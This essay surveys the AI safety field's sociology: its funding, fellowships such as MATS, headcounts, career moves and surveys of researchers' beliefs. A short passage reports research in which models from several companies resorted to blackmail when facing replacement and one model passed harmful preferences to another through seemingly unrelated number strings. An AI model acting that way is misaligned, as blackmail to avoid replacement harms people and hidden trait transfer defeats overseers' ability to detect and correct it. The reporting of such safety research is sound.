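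Grants bring in authors who might never have visited a forum. The Future Fund paid for some computer science professors to spend a semester on safety research instead of teaching. Ahmed told Hendrix that the professors thought of the money as just another grant and did not look into the ideas behind it. The field gained papers by people who already had a reputation in computer science.

Entrants in prize competitions submit code or a paper that meets a stated technical challenge, and the winners share up to $1 million. These competitions can attract people with no interest in longtermism. The organizers choose the problem and the judges decide what counts as solving it, so whoever pays for the prize has some influence over both. Ahmed and colleagues noticed that academic computer science conferences had begun to host these competitions, as part of an effort to bring AI safety into the mainstream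 of the field.

The four activities reinforce one another. Ahmed and colleagues imagine a computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums, takes a job building language models and spends the evenings reading safety papers posted on the same forums. The student never has to agree with the founders' philosophy. People wearing effective altruist merchandise told Ahmed that they did not accept all the ideas but really liked the community. She thought many of them wanted somewhere to talk about these subjects and be taken seriously.

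### One community or several

Interviews with people inside the field suggest that it is less unified than the epistemic community Ahmed and colleagues describe. *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024) reports on interviews with 17 safety experts, conducted between March 2023 and February 2024, about how human-level AI might arrive, what could go wrong and what the field should do. Many held the traditional view that the main threat is a takeover by misaligned AI. But the interviewer met more opposition to such views than expected, and found the field more divided on important questions than an outsider might infer.

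Both findings can be right, because people can share funders, forums and a vocabulary and still draw different conclusions, as economists do. The interviews are stronger evidence against Ahmed's further worry about an "epistemic monoculture", in which a few ideas crowd out the rest. She raised this as a question, not a finding, and she told Overthink that the community is very divided on regulation.

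The field could still be a monoculture in a narrower sense. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh warn that by tying safety work to existential risk, it may exclude researchers who are committed to safety but approach it differently. Interviews with established experts cannot detect this, because they leave out the people who were put off.

Public documents are an unreliable guide to membership. Ahmed and her colleagues found forum posts in which members advised each other to omit or play down a project's connection with effective altruism, so a reader who relies on self-description will miss such projects. Grant lists can lead a reader to count a professor who took the money for a free semester as a member of the movement. When Ahmed presented the study, a philosopher asked whether the community had a culture of disclosure, like the statements that accompany research paid for by the tobacco industry. Ahmed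 said it had the opposite. Routine disclosure would help outsiders judge the research and protect researchers from critics who guess at their loyalties.

### Company staff and academics on automating AI research

Interviews can also help explain why people in different jobs believe different things. In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) asked 25 researchers whether AI systems would come to do the work of AI researchers. They also asked about an "intelligence explosion", in which each system designs a better successor faster than the one before it did, until the process can continue without people. The interviews took place in August and September 2025 and lasted 40 to 60 minutes. Seven participants worked at frontier companies, four had left one, nine were academics, and the other five came from nonprofits, a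 startup and large technology companies. All were AI researchers, but only some worked on safety.

Twenty of the 25 interviewees called automated AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. They mainly feared that it would amplify every other danger and move too fast for institutions to respond. They disagreed about how close it was. Most frontier-company staff saw a fairly clear path to it through steady improvement, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as the difficulty of having original ideas or recognizing good ones. All the company staff said they discussed the subject regularly at work, and some said their managers encouraged it. One academic said that anyone who raised it at a university risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot".

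Participants offered two main explanations for the divide. One was that people inside the companies have direct knowledge. A former company researcher said they had watched two rounds of rapid progress and had seen the sceptics' earlier arguments fail each time. The other was that the "deep believers" leave universities for the companies, which fill up with people who already expected fast progress. Some participants also pointed to incentives, saying that companies have reason to exaggerate because they answer to investors, while academics answer to reviewers who reward criticism. A professor remarked that in universities, anyone who isn't criticizing is assumed not to know enough.

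Comparing former employees with current staff is a rough way to separate the explanations. Both groups had the same inside view, so if direct knowledge were the main cause, they should mostly agree. The four former employees had mixed views on the path to automation, which is slight evidence against direct knowledge as the main cause. But four people is a very small sample, and some may have left because they already had doubts, or before the latest progress. A better test would follow the same researchers from a university into a company. Events will also settle part of the dispute, since participants named milestones that would change their minds, such as a system that can complete a 40-hour research task on its own.

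The study is more useful for the reasons people gave than for its percentages. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, and about one in seven agreed to take part. Ten of the 25 participants came through recommendations or contacts made at MATS, the safety training programme that also funded the study. People who find a subject fanciful are also less likely to spend an hour on it. One author developed the interview categories alone. For the charts, the team had Claude, Anthropic's model, classify each participant's position, although Anthropic staff were among the interviewees. The counts also vary within the paper. In the summary, 17 of 25 participants expect companies to increasingly keep research-capable AI for internal or government use, while in the results section the figure is half of the 20 who addressed the question clearly. The two figures may rest on different wordings, but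 the gap is a reason not to quote either as the opinion of AI researchers.

### Why safety researchers seldom study people

*Studying People to Study AI*, a second interview study from 2026, deals with research methods. It starts from the observation that researchers in AI safety and AI ethics seldom collect data from people, although both fields exist to prevent harm to people. They more often run a model through a fixed set of test questions, or use a language model to simulate how a person would react. A team from Toronto and Montreal surveyed 93 researchers about this and interviewed 17 of them. The team recruited most participants through a 2026 conference on safe and ethical AI that draws both communities. By main area, 32 worked on technical questions, 26 on sociotechnical ones (how people and AI systems affect each other), 25 on governance and 10 on ethical or normative theory. About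 71 per cent worked in universities, and more than 90 per cent lived in North America or Europe.

Respondents from all four areas agreed that studies of people produce valuable evidence. Several interviewees, including technical ones, criticized their own field's tests for poor construct validity, meaning that the tests do not measure what their names suggest. One complained that people have an "obsession with a single metric" and make up a scale from 0 to 100 that is "totally arbitrary". A model's score for harmful answers, for instance, may be weak evidence of whether anyone who reads the answers comes to harm.

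They still did few such studies, mostly because they lacked time, money and access to participants. Some also described pressure from supervisors and institutions. Beliefs played a part too, as technical researchers valued research on people less than the others did, and they worked with other disciplines less often. This fits Knorr Cetina's account, since researchers trained on benchmarks will tend to trust them. It also matches the measured split between safety and ethics authors, who mostly co-author papers within their own group.

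The team compares the situation to explainable AI, the effort to make systems give reasons for their outputs. Its developers assumed that explanations would help people use AI well. When others later tested this on users, they found that explanations could make people rely on the system too much and make worse decisions. A safety technique might fail in the same way without any benchmark revealing it.

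The sample favours the study's conclusion, however. The authors have expertise in research on people, and they acknowledge that the interview volunteers were probably already interested in such research. Ten of the 17 had some experience of it. This bias makes the finding about technical researchers stronger, because a sample of sympathizers would tend to hide such a difference.

### The argument from ancestry

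Other scholars have studied the community by reading its books and tracing where its ideas came from. The best-known of these readings is Gebru and Torres's 2024 paper in the same issue of First Monday. It groups seven movements under the acronym TESCREAL: transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Torres, who belonged to this world for ten years and worked on AI safety, set out the reasoning in the interview with Hendrix:

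1. Profit alone does not explain why the leading AI companies exist. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took from these movements the belief that superhuman AI would be the most important event in history.
2. The movements hope that such an AI will let people re-engineer themselves, live forever and settle space. They fear that a badly designed one will kill everyone.
3. Their writers count a failure to reach that future as an existential catastrophe, and they count "post-human" descendants as part of humanity. In their terms, our species could disappear without human extinction having occurred.
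4. The hope of replacing present-day people with superior ones continues the aims of eugenics, and almost all of those who drew up the plan were white men at elite universities or in Silicon Valley.
5. AI safety grew out of the same movements. Officials who hear its warnings should therefore know that the people giving them want to build superhuman AI too, and may mean something unusual by "existential risk".

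*Whose Safety?* (2026), a paper on anti-Blackness and AI safety, builds on this genealogy. Jenna Burrell, one of the journal issue's editors, concluded from Gebru and Torres's work that engineers should return to building AI for particular tasks, such as diagnosing a disease, because they can understand and control a single-purpose system far better than a general-purpose one.

Much of the history is sound, but it doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. An experimenter can test whether a trained model will deceive its testers without having any opinion about settling space. The warnings also have sources decades older than LessWrong and effective altruism. Wiener wrote his warning about learning machines in 1949, and Field and colleagues credit the idea of an intelligence explosion to the mathematician I. J. Good, writing in 1966. Torres blames Eliezer Yudkowsky for helping to get DeepMind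 founded and funded. If Torres is right, Yudkowsky's warnings had a terrible side effect, but they could still be correct.

The origins of a claim matter more when listeners have to take it on trust. A minister who cannot evaluate an alignment paper has to rely on the judgement of the person explaining it, and is entitled to know what that person hopes for. Origins also matter more when a claim contains a value judgement. The usual definition of existential risk includes the permanent loss of humanity's prospects, and it is fair to ask which prospects and who chose them. The answer affects how much money should go to preventing extinction rather than relieving present suffering, since that calculation often depends on enormous future populations. It makes no difference for the most feared outcome, in which AI kills everyone, because that would be a disaster on any definition.

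The argument is weak as a description of today's entrants, and Torres concedes much of the point. Gebru and Torres write in their paper that many employees of the AI companies do not share the vision or do not know how close they are to it. Torres has contacts at DeepMind who are critical of it. Most of the people Ahmed interviewed struck her as earnest, and not all of them were effective altruists or longtermists. The journalist Jasmine Sun has attended the parties and conferences of Silicon Valley's AI subcultures and interviewed people off the record. She met a man who thought superintelligent AIs more deserving of a future than humans, but Qureshi quotes her in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum as saying that she did not think this belief was common in the companies. Funding has also changed, with government money overtaking philanthropy around 2023, according to *A Genealogy of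 AI Safety*, a data study posted on LessWrong.

Supporters of the argument can fairly reply that an institution can pursue its founders' aims through people who don't share them. A job board that ranks careers by their effect on existential risk will steer applicants towards work on that risk whatever they think of transhumanism. Asking employees about their beliefs cannot test this. A better test would compare the projects chosen by organizations that the founding movements set up with those chosen by organizations that arose elsewhere, such as university engineering departments. If the two sets of projects look alike, an organization's origins no longer matter much.

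The critics can support some of their concerns without the genealogy. Ahmed, for example, mentions face-recognition systems that have led police to arrest the wrong person. If safety funders give little money to such cases, anyone can show this from their grants, without tracing the funders' ideas back to eugenics. An argument based on grants would also be harder to dismiss, since it would not attribute to a large group beliefs that many of its members reject.

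### Forum posts, preprints and peer review

Critics with no interest in ancestry also object to how the community publishes. Much of its research appears as forum posts or preprints, papers that authors put online before a journal accepts them. Forum readers tend to share the author's assumptions, so they may catch a mistake in the reasoning but miss a premise that an outsider would question. Transformer suggests that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual ecosystem, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths.

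The usual defence is that journals are too slow. A researcher at a frontier company told Field and colleagues that the length of tasks AI systems can complete had been doubling about every four months. At that rate, systems can handle tasks eight times as long after a paper has spent a year in review. Researchers who found a dangerous behaviour in a new model would have good reason to publish at once. Universities also used to treat the subject as an embarrassment, so the field might have waited a very long time for sympathetic reviewers.

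The critics have had the same experience. Burrell and her co-editor, Jacob Metcalf, told Hendrix that the papers in the First Monday issue had been hard to publish. Earlier reviewers had called some of them too negative about the computing community or too sweeping. The editors arranged what Metcalf called a "supportive" process, in which they collected the earlier feedback and the authors reviewed each other's work. The process may have improved the papers, but it did not expose them to hostile readers, a complaint critics also make about the Alignment Forum. Ahmed and colleagues' study and Gebru and Torres's paper appeared in that issue.

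Urgency can justify posting a result before outside review but not skipping that review, because researchers can post a paper today and still send it to a journal or a known sceptic. Outside review is most needed for the claims that are supposed to be most urgent, since companies and governments may act on them before anyone has tried to repeat the experiment. Conventional peer review is not a substitute for repeating the experiment, because referees usually read a paper without rerunning its experiments.

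Navaie's proposed code of research norms sets out what an alignment paper should show rather than where it should appear. Researchers could apply written norms to a forum post as easily as to a journal article, and doing so would take little extra time. Someone outside the researchers' own circle would still have to check that they had followed the norms.

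## Records of jobs, training and money

Under Frickel and Gross's theory, a movement should grow where someone pays for jobs and fellowships. Testing this requires a count of the people in the field, and the usual starting point is Stephen McAleese's, published in September 2025. He estimated that about 600 full-time equivalents (FTEs, a headcount in which two half-time workers count as one) worked on technical AI safety research and about 500 on other work, such as policy, governance and advocacy. His estimates for 2022 were 300 and 100. If both sets of figures are right, the field nearly tripled in three years.

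### Auditing the headcount

McAleese counted by hand, finding organizations through web searches and an AI research tool, visiting their websites, and estimating how many people at each worked on AI safety. His technical list has 70 organizations, a few of which have closed. The active ones have 620 full-time equivalent staff (FTEs). The other list has 45 organizations and 489 FTEs. He published both lists in full, so others can check them.

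Some of the mistakes are small. Apart Research, a nonprofit, appears twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40. Deleting the smaller entry lowers the active technical total from 620 to 610, and deleting the larger one lowers it to 580. The rows of the technical list also add up to 649, but McAleese gives their sum as 645.

McAleese lists 40 technical FTEs at Anthropic, 30 at Google DeepMind, 15 at OpenAI and 5 at Meta. Together they make up 90 of the 620, or about one in seven. McAleese does not list any at Elon Musk's company xAI. A count from March 2026 is much higher. For a Bloomberg column, the business intelligence firm Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites and news articles and found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. Mint's reprint of the column, *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, puts 119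 of them at Anthropic.

Replacing McAleese's 85 with Glass.ai's 373 for the same companies would raise the technical total to about 900. That is probably too high, because Glass.ai used a wide definition that included security staff, temporary fellows and people who report bugs for a reward, and because six months had passed. But the three companies that replied to the columnist all said the estimate was too low, though none gave its own figure. OpenAI's 15 may be more accurate than it looks, since Fortune (2024) had reported an exodus of safety researchers from the company a year earlier.

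McAleese's count also misses many university researchers. It includes 14 university groups with about 125 FTEs, most listed under a professor or a safety centre, but not a doctoral student who works on alignment in an ordinary computer science department. McAleese has accepted the objection that he counted the staff of AI safety organizations rather than everyone in the field. Including everyone else would raise the total, but nobody knows by how much. As one indication of the scale, the number of researchers who list AI governance as an interest on Google Scholar rose from 45 in 2022 to more than 300 in 2025.

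A few entries are too high. The non-technical list has 25 FTEs at the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge, but a researcher there thought only about a quarter of its work was relevant. Counting only that share would remove 19 FTEs. The list also gives 15 FTEs each to the AI Now Institute and the Ada Lovelace Institute, which work largely on present harms. Harding and Kirk-Giannini's broad definition of AI safety would include these FTEs, but the narrow one would exclude most of them.

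The growth rate is less reliable than the total. McAleese searched more thoroughly the second time and added some people who had already been working in 2022, which explains part of the apparent doubling of technical staff. But his growth curve seems to inflate the early years, so the 21 per cent annual growth he calculated for technical staff is probably too low. He gives each organization one staff figure and a founding year, and seems to count its current staff from the year it was founded. Google DeepMind's 30 safety researchers would then be counted from 2010.

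In spring 2026, people who study hiring in the field were still asking for a count of how many people worked in it that year. They expected training programmes to produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026, about twice McAleese's total for the entire field. Either the field is much larger than he found, or many fellows will not get a job in it.

The field is small by any of these figures. The four companies that Glass.ai examined have more than 11,000 employees, and even by its generous count only about 3 per cent of them work on safety. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, found about 1.6 million advertisements for AI development jobs in the United States between 2010 and early 2026.

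### Routes into the field

The usual way to become a researcher is to take a doctorate, and computer science departments now have plenty of applicants who want to study safety. But a doctorate takes years, and people who expect human-level AI soon are reluctant to wait. One young researcher told Marketplace, an American business news programme, that she was reconsidering a PhD for this reason. Others start with career advice from 80,000 Hours, or from newer services such as Successif that help experienced professionals change fields.

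Fellowships have become the most common way for researchers to enter the field. The best-known is MATS, which began in late 2021. It pairs each fellow with a mentor for 12 weeks, usually in Berkeley or London, and some stay for another six months or more. Its summer 2026 round was its largest, with 120 places and 100 mentors, according to MATS.

MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* (2026) follows the 2,203 people who applied for one round. MATS first used a language model to remove about 200 who clearly fell short, then used language models to mark the remaining applications against written criteria. After that, 804 people applied to particular mentors. The mentors ranked 189 of them, and 126 received offers, or 5.7 per cent of the original 2,203.

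| Track | Applicants | Reached mentor review | Received an offer | Offer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical | 1,683 | 638 | 107 | 6.4% |
| Theory | 687 | 229 | 36 | 5.2% |
| Policy and strategy | 445 | 201 | 17 | 3.8% |
| Technical governance | 373 | 157 | 20 | 5.4% |
| Computing infrastructure | 277 | 69 | 6 | 2.2% |

Applicants could choose several tracks, and each offer appears in the row for every track its holder had chosen. People who had chosen the empirical track, which consists mainly of experiments on existing models, received 85 per cent of the offers. The work of the philosophers who helped to found the field would fall under other tracks.

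MATS has also published its scoring formula for the empirical track. Research skills count for half the score, technical execution for 35 per cent and soft skills for 15 per cent. Within technical execution, machine-learning engineering counts for half, software engineering for 30 per cent and mathematics for 20 per cent. If an applicant's earlier research is only distantly related to the work of the mentors they apply to, MATS multiplies the research score by 0.6. An applicant with otherwise full marks would then score 80 out of 100. The penalty is sensible for a 12-week project, but it favours people who already do the kind of research the mentors do.

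In a review of its last five rounds, MATS (2026) looked for the qualities that predict success. A commercial coding test predicted admission fairly well. In 70 to 78 per cent of pairs of one successful and one unsuccessful applicant, the successful one had the higher score. But among people who were admitted, test scores had almost no relation to mentors' later ratings, and MATS recommends giving the test less weight or dropping it. The evidence for this recommendation is weaker than it appears, because mentors rate only the people who were admitted. Most of them had done well on the test, so their scores varied too little to explain much of the difference in ratings. MATS would learn more by admitting some people with low scores and seeing how they did.

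Everything in the application together explained between 8 and 34 per cent of the variation in mentors' ratings, depending on the round. Selection therefore depends partly on chance, and many rejected applicants would probably have done as well as those who got in. Applying can also take a lot of time. In *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results*, yeedrag (2025) logged 22 hours on a single MATS application that ended without an offer.

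Connections help applicants. A reference from an AI safety organization predicted selection better than any other kind of reference. This may reflect merit, since such a referee can judge the applicant's work, or it may reflect only familiarity. Alex Altair, who was choosing people for Dovetail, a small research group, told Transformer that hiring someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. People without a research background depend on connections even more, because most fellowships select for research skills. Organizations complain that they cannot find experienced managers and operations staff, although their advertisements attract hundreds of applicants.

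Other programmes are just as selective. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, says it accepts about 3 per cent of applicants. Anthropic runs its own fellowship, and OpenAI opened one in September 2026. OpenAI describes its fellowship as support for "independent" research by outsiders, who work closely with mentors from the company. Anthropic also recruits staff through its programme. More than 40 per cent of its first fellows later joined Anthropic full-time, according to its announcement, *Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*.

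MATS says on its website that 75 per cent of its pre-2026 alumni work in AI alignment, transparency and security. In an earlier announcement, it put the figure at 80 per cent for those who had finished before 2025, and said that more than 200 alumni worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and a few nonprofits. About a tenth had helped to found an organization, such as Apollo Research. MATS warns in its own review that its alumni survey is voluntary and that more successful alumni are more likely to respond, so figures based on it are best read as upper limits.

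MATS says it had supported more than 500 researchers by early 2026. If 75 per cent of them stayed in the field, the programme supplied about 375 people, equal to a third of McAleese's total. Even if the true share is lower, MATS's criteria for choosing candidates have had a large effect on who works in the field.

These records support Frickel and Gross's theory only in part. MATS accepted 33 per cent of applicants in summer 2022 and 4.3 per cent in summer 2025. Applications rose about twentyfold over three years, starting around the release of ChatGPT, while the number of places grew far more slowly. People seem to have become interested because of what the models could do, as the theory's critics would expect, but the number who could act on that interest depended on the number of funded places. Part of the rise in applications may have come from applicants now being able to use one set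 of polished answers for several fellowships.

### Degrees and demographics

Nobody keeps a register of members' degrees, and the best-known researchers have very different credentials. Eliezer Yudkowsky has no degree. Neither does Chris Olah, who co-founded Anthropic and is a leading figure in interpretability, the study of how models compute their answers. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has a doctorate in biophysics, and Paul Christiano has one in computer science. Stuart Russell is a professor, as is Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award who founded the safety nonprofit LawZero in 2025. (Such prizes carry more weight in public letters than in hiring.)

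Newcomers need evidence of research ability more than a particular degree. MATS's formula does not score degrees separately, and MATS found in a review that publication record was the most consistent predictor of mentors' ratings. In practice, publications and degrees overlap, since most people write their first papers at a university. A self-taught person can still get in, but probably has a harder time than in 2005, when posting good arguments on a forum was enough. An applicant today competes with more than 2,000 others, many of whom have published.

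There is little demographic data on AI safety researchers. The surveys showing a young, mostly white and male membership with degrees from leading universities cover effective altruists, and many safety researchers are not effective altruists. MATS did not record gender and race until its seventh round. When it moved to central and partly blinded review in 2026, it set out to check whether the change had affected who got in (MATS, *Did demographic outcomes change across cohorts?*, 2026). Such figures cover applicants to only one American programme, but they make it possible to tell whether a skew comes from the applicant pool or from the selection process.

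Most of the organizations on McAleese's lists are American or British. The technical list has only one clearly Chinese entry, a group of 10 at Peking University. Some of this imbalance comes from his method, because a search in English for groups that call themselves AI safety organizations will miss Chinese institutes that do similar work under other names.

The field also has many more junior people than senior ones. Fellowships bring in graduates who need supervision, but too few experienced researchers are available to supervise them. Employers therefore hire only people who can work with little help, which makes a first job harder to get.

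### Philanthropy and the collapse of FTX

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the field's largest private funder. In about two years from January 2024, it gave more than $205 million to groups and individuals working on advanced AI, by Transformer's count. It probably supplies well over half of the field's philanthropic money. The other large donors mostly have ties to effective altruism too, and they pay for much of the training, including MATS.

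In 2026 perhaps only 30 to 60 grantmakers in the world worked on AI safety, and together they gave away hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Some had come almost straight from graduate school. Foundations say they prefer a young person who shares their aims to an experienced one who may not, because experience is easier to acquire. This makes sense for each foundation, but it leaves few other sources of funding for projects that don't fit the grantmakers' shared assumptions. Grantmakers also say they turn away or never examine promising projects for lack of time.

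Governments now spend more on AI safety than philanthropists do, but the money a state spends on its own institute does little to help nonprofits that depend on donors. American federal research agencies have shown limited interest in alignment. Researchers who want independence from both companies and the state usually need a grant from a small group of foundations.

The FTX Future Fund, launched by Sam Bankman-Fried's foundation in February 2022, was briefly an alternative source of funding. By September it had committed about $160 million across all its causes, which included AI safety, pandemics and the effective altruism movement. In November FTX, his cryptocurrency exchange, went bankrupt and the fund's staff resigned. Some grantees never received money they had already planned to spend. Others had to worry about repaying their grants, because the money had come from a business that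 was defrauding its customers. In 2023 the managers of the bankruptcy sought information from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, about $6.5 million that FTX had given it. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud that year.

McAleese's figures show the field growing through 2023, and its non-technical part growing faster than before, despite the loss of FTX, the field's second-largest private funder. This might suggest that growth did not depend on money alone. But OpenAI released ChatGPT in the same month that FTX failed, and the British government began hiring safety researchers a few months later, so the figures cannot separate the effect of losing FTX from the effects of new interest and new money.

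In 2022 Bankman-Fried and his firm also invested about $500 million in Anthropic, a frontier company. This was roughly three times what the Future Fund committed in grants. FTX's bankruptcy managers sold the shares in 2024 for about $1.3 billion, which went towards repaying FTX's customers.

### Salaries, stipends and shares

Companies pay much more than universities. A doctoral student in computer science receives about a fifth of the median salary of OpenAI's technical staff, according to Transformer. For its winter 2027 fellowship, MATS offers $6,400 a month plus housing, meals and travel. *Anthropic Opens AI Safety Fellows Program With $15K Monthly Compute* (Almeida, 2026) reports that Anthropic's fellows receive $3,850 a week, which is about $200,000 over a full year. An Anthropic fellow therefore earns more than twice as much as a MATS fellow, not counting MATS's free housing.

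Some people accept much lower pay to do this work. Matthew Khoriaty told Marketplace that he had turned down a software job at Amazon paying nearly $200,000 a year for a fellowship at Pivotal at a third of the pay. Giving up that much money is good evidence of sincerity. Taking a safety job at a frontier company is weaker evidence, since someone who cared only about money might take it too. Company researchers may still be sincere, and many of them chose the subject before it paid well.

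Employees' shares are harder to trace than their salaries because private companies do not publish what each employee owns. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI employees sold about $6.6 billion of shares to investors. An employee's shares lose value if regulation or a pause holds the company back, and someone who resigns early may have to give them up.

It is uncertain how owning shares in an AI company affects employees' judgement. Someone who believes that AI may kill everyone has reasons to slow it down that outweigh any shareholding. The financial incentive would have more influence on smaller, less certain questions, such as whether a test result is bad enough to delay a release. Comparing the recommendations of employees with large and small holdings would test this, but only the companies have the data.

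Money from Anthropic shares may soon pay for much of the field's independent work as well. Anthropic's founders have promised to give away 80 per cent of their wealth, and many of its early employees have ties to effective altruism. In spring 2026 some people in the field expected that a stock-market listing by Anthropic would bring in more money than the existing grantmakers could handle. This would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, but a nonprofit that tests Anthropic's models could then depend on donors whose wealth rises and falls with Anthropic's reputation.

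### Computing power and access to models

Researchers outside AI companies lack computing power as well as money. MATS gives fellows in its technical tracks up to $16,000 a month for computing, and Anthropic's fellowship provides about $15,000. That is enough to run many experiments on existing models, but not to train a leading one.

Researchers outside the companies also have limited access to the models. They can send questions to a commercial model and study its answers. To see how the model computes those answers, they need its weights, the billions of numbers that training produces, and companies keep the weights of their best models secret. Outsiders who study interpretability therefore mostly use models with published weights. Working at a company only partly solves this problem, since some employees told the publication Transformer that they had little more access than academics.

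The most direct evidence that dependence on companies alters research comes from restrictions on publishing. Around 2022, OpenAI and DeepMind began limiting what their staff could publish as they turned their research into products. A former OpenAI employee described to Transformer an "enormous apparatus" of policy, communications and legal staff who read through papers for anything unflattering and commented mostly on appearances. He said this affected which projects people chose, because no one wants to spend months on work that the company may not release. A former OpenAI researcher also complained that claims about AI's benefits had to meet a much lower standard than claims about its dangers.

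This complaint comes from people who have left and who spoke anonymously to one magazine. Jacob Hilton, who worked at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, remembered more freedom and said he had been "relatively well-insulated" from commercial work, though he doubted that this would still be possible. The two accounts could both be true if conditions worsened over time. If the complaint is right, the published record is biased in a way readers can't detect, because it doesn't show the projects that researchers never started.

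Companies can also influence what outside researchers study. Mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the exact procedure a model uses to produce an answer, became very popular with newcomers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, considers it misguided and attributes its popularity to the views of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers close to them. Naomi Saphra of Harvard and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe made a similar point jokingly, writing that students need advisers, funders need grant recipients, and "There is free pizza." But Hendrycks competes for the same attention and money, and researchers may have chosen the subject because it interested them. Google DeepMind pulled back from some of this work in late 2025 after disappointing results. If outside researchers now do the same, that would suggest companies influence their choice of topics, unless they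 are responding to the same results.

Influence over research topics is easier to see in company fellowships. Anthropic publishes a list of areas it wants fellows to study, including how people can oversee systems more capable than themselves and how to control untrustworthy models. Fellows have still produced results that are awkward for the industry. In one project that Anthropic describes, models from several companies resorted to blackmail in tests where they faced replacement. In another, a model passed its preferences, including harmful ones, to a second model through strings of numbers that seemed unrelated to them. But a list of technical problems is less likely to lead anyone to ask whether Anthropic should be building such models.

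None of this measures how large the effect is. A study could compare the later topics of researchers who narrowly won and researchers who narrowly missed a grant of computing power or access to a model. MATS already has suitable data, because it made 126 offers and ranked the next 63 applicants on a waiting list.

### Moves between companies

*Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) traced the careers of about 60 leading figures across some 40 organizations and found that OpenAI was the origin or destination of more moves than any other organization. Many of the people who built OpenAI and its rivals had earlier trained at Google Brain, Google's former AI research group. Olah and Amodei both worked there before joining OpenAI and then founding Anthropic.

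The study claims that safety researchers tend to leave OpenAI for Anthropic or a new company, while people with more commercial interests stay or come back. The main examples are the group that founded Anthropic in 2020 and 2021 and Jan Leike, who had co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI and joined Anthropic after leaving in May 2024. Ilya Sutskever, the team's other leader, left the same month and co-founded a new company, Safe Superintelligence. In the other direction, three researchers who had left OpenAI to help start Thinking Machines Lab, a new AI company, returned together in January 2026. Fletcher and Khan conclude that safety expertise is collecting outside OpenAI, the largest company, and so has little direct effect on OpenAI's models.

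These moves only partly fit Hirschman's theory. He expected criticism inside an organization to weaken when the people who care most leave, and that may have happened at OpenAI. But the people who left also took their methods with them. Jared Kaplan's scaling research at OpenAI, which predicts how much a model improves with more data and computing power, later guided work on Anthropic's models too. Fletcher and Khan think Anthropic's founding sped up the race that its founders had partly hoped to moderate.

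The study cannot show how common such moves are, because it covers prominent people, mostly founders and executives, and someone who stays in one job for ten years adds no moves to the network. It gives no departure rates, so it cannot establish that safety researchers leave OpenAI more often than other staff do. It also gives no separate rule for deciding who counts as a safety researcher, which risks putting people in that category because they left. Some people are hard to classify. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who developed methods for training models with human feedback, moved to Anthropic in August 2024 and left within months for Thinking Machines Lab, where he joined Lilian Weng, a former head of safety research at OpenAI.

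Fletcher and Khan also report that the founders of Anthropic and Thinking Machines Lab had typically spent two to four years at OpenAI, and they infer that frontier companies are in constant flux. These founders had all left OpenAI, so their time there is a poor guide to how long its staff usually stay. The study also wrongly describes Google's deal with Character.AI and Meta's with Scale AI as acquisitions. Google bought a licence and hired the founders, and Meta bought a minority stake.

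Staff lists for whole safety teams, taken at regular intervals, would be much better evidence. Researchers could compile them from papers' author lists and public career profiles, much as Glass.ai did for a single date. They could then compare departure rates for safety staff and other staff at the same company, and follow the people who left quietly as well as those whose resignations made the news.

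## Surveys of what safety researchers and other AI researchers believe

Job and grant records show where safety researchers work and who pays them, but not what they believe. Questionnaires are the main source on that. Most of them went to AI researchers in general, so they describe the safety community's colleagues better than the community itself. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, compared the two directly. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes a catastrophe.)

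If safety researchers worry more than their peers, their work may have changed their minds, they may know arguments that other researchers haven't heard, or people who were already worried may have chosen the job. The explanation affects how much weight to give their views. If the whole difference comes from who chose the job, learning what safety researchers know probably wouldn't change a sceptic's mind.

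### Field's comparison

Field emailed 1,090 people, mostly authors of papers at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, and received 111 responses. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Field based the statements on objections that AI experts had raised in 42 earlier interviews. Some mention artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Field defined as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists. The average ratings for seven of the statements were:

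| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs if they behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Existing machine-learning methods can produce AGI | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Drives for self-preservation will emerge in advanced AIs | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
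| Some AIs may have a welfare we should care about | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

The groups hardly differ on self-preservation, although it is a central premise of the argument that AI could escape human control. They differ far more on whether people could switch such a system off and on how soon it might exist.

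The safety researchers' averages come from only seven people. Field gives the share of respondents in each type of job as 66.3, 16.3, 9.3 and 8.1 per cent. These figures fit 57 academics, 14 industry staff, 8 safety researchers and 7 others, a total of 86 rather than 111. But all nine of the safety researchers' averages are whole numbers divided by seven, rounded to two decimal places (1.57 is 11 divided by 7), and eight people could not have produced them. One of the eight probably did not rate the statements.

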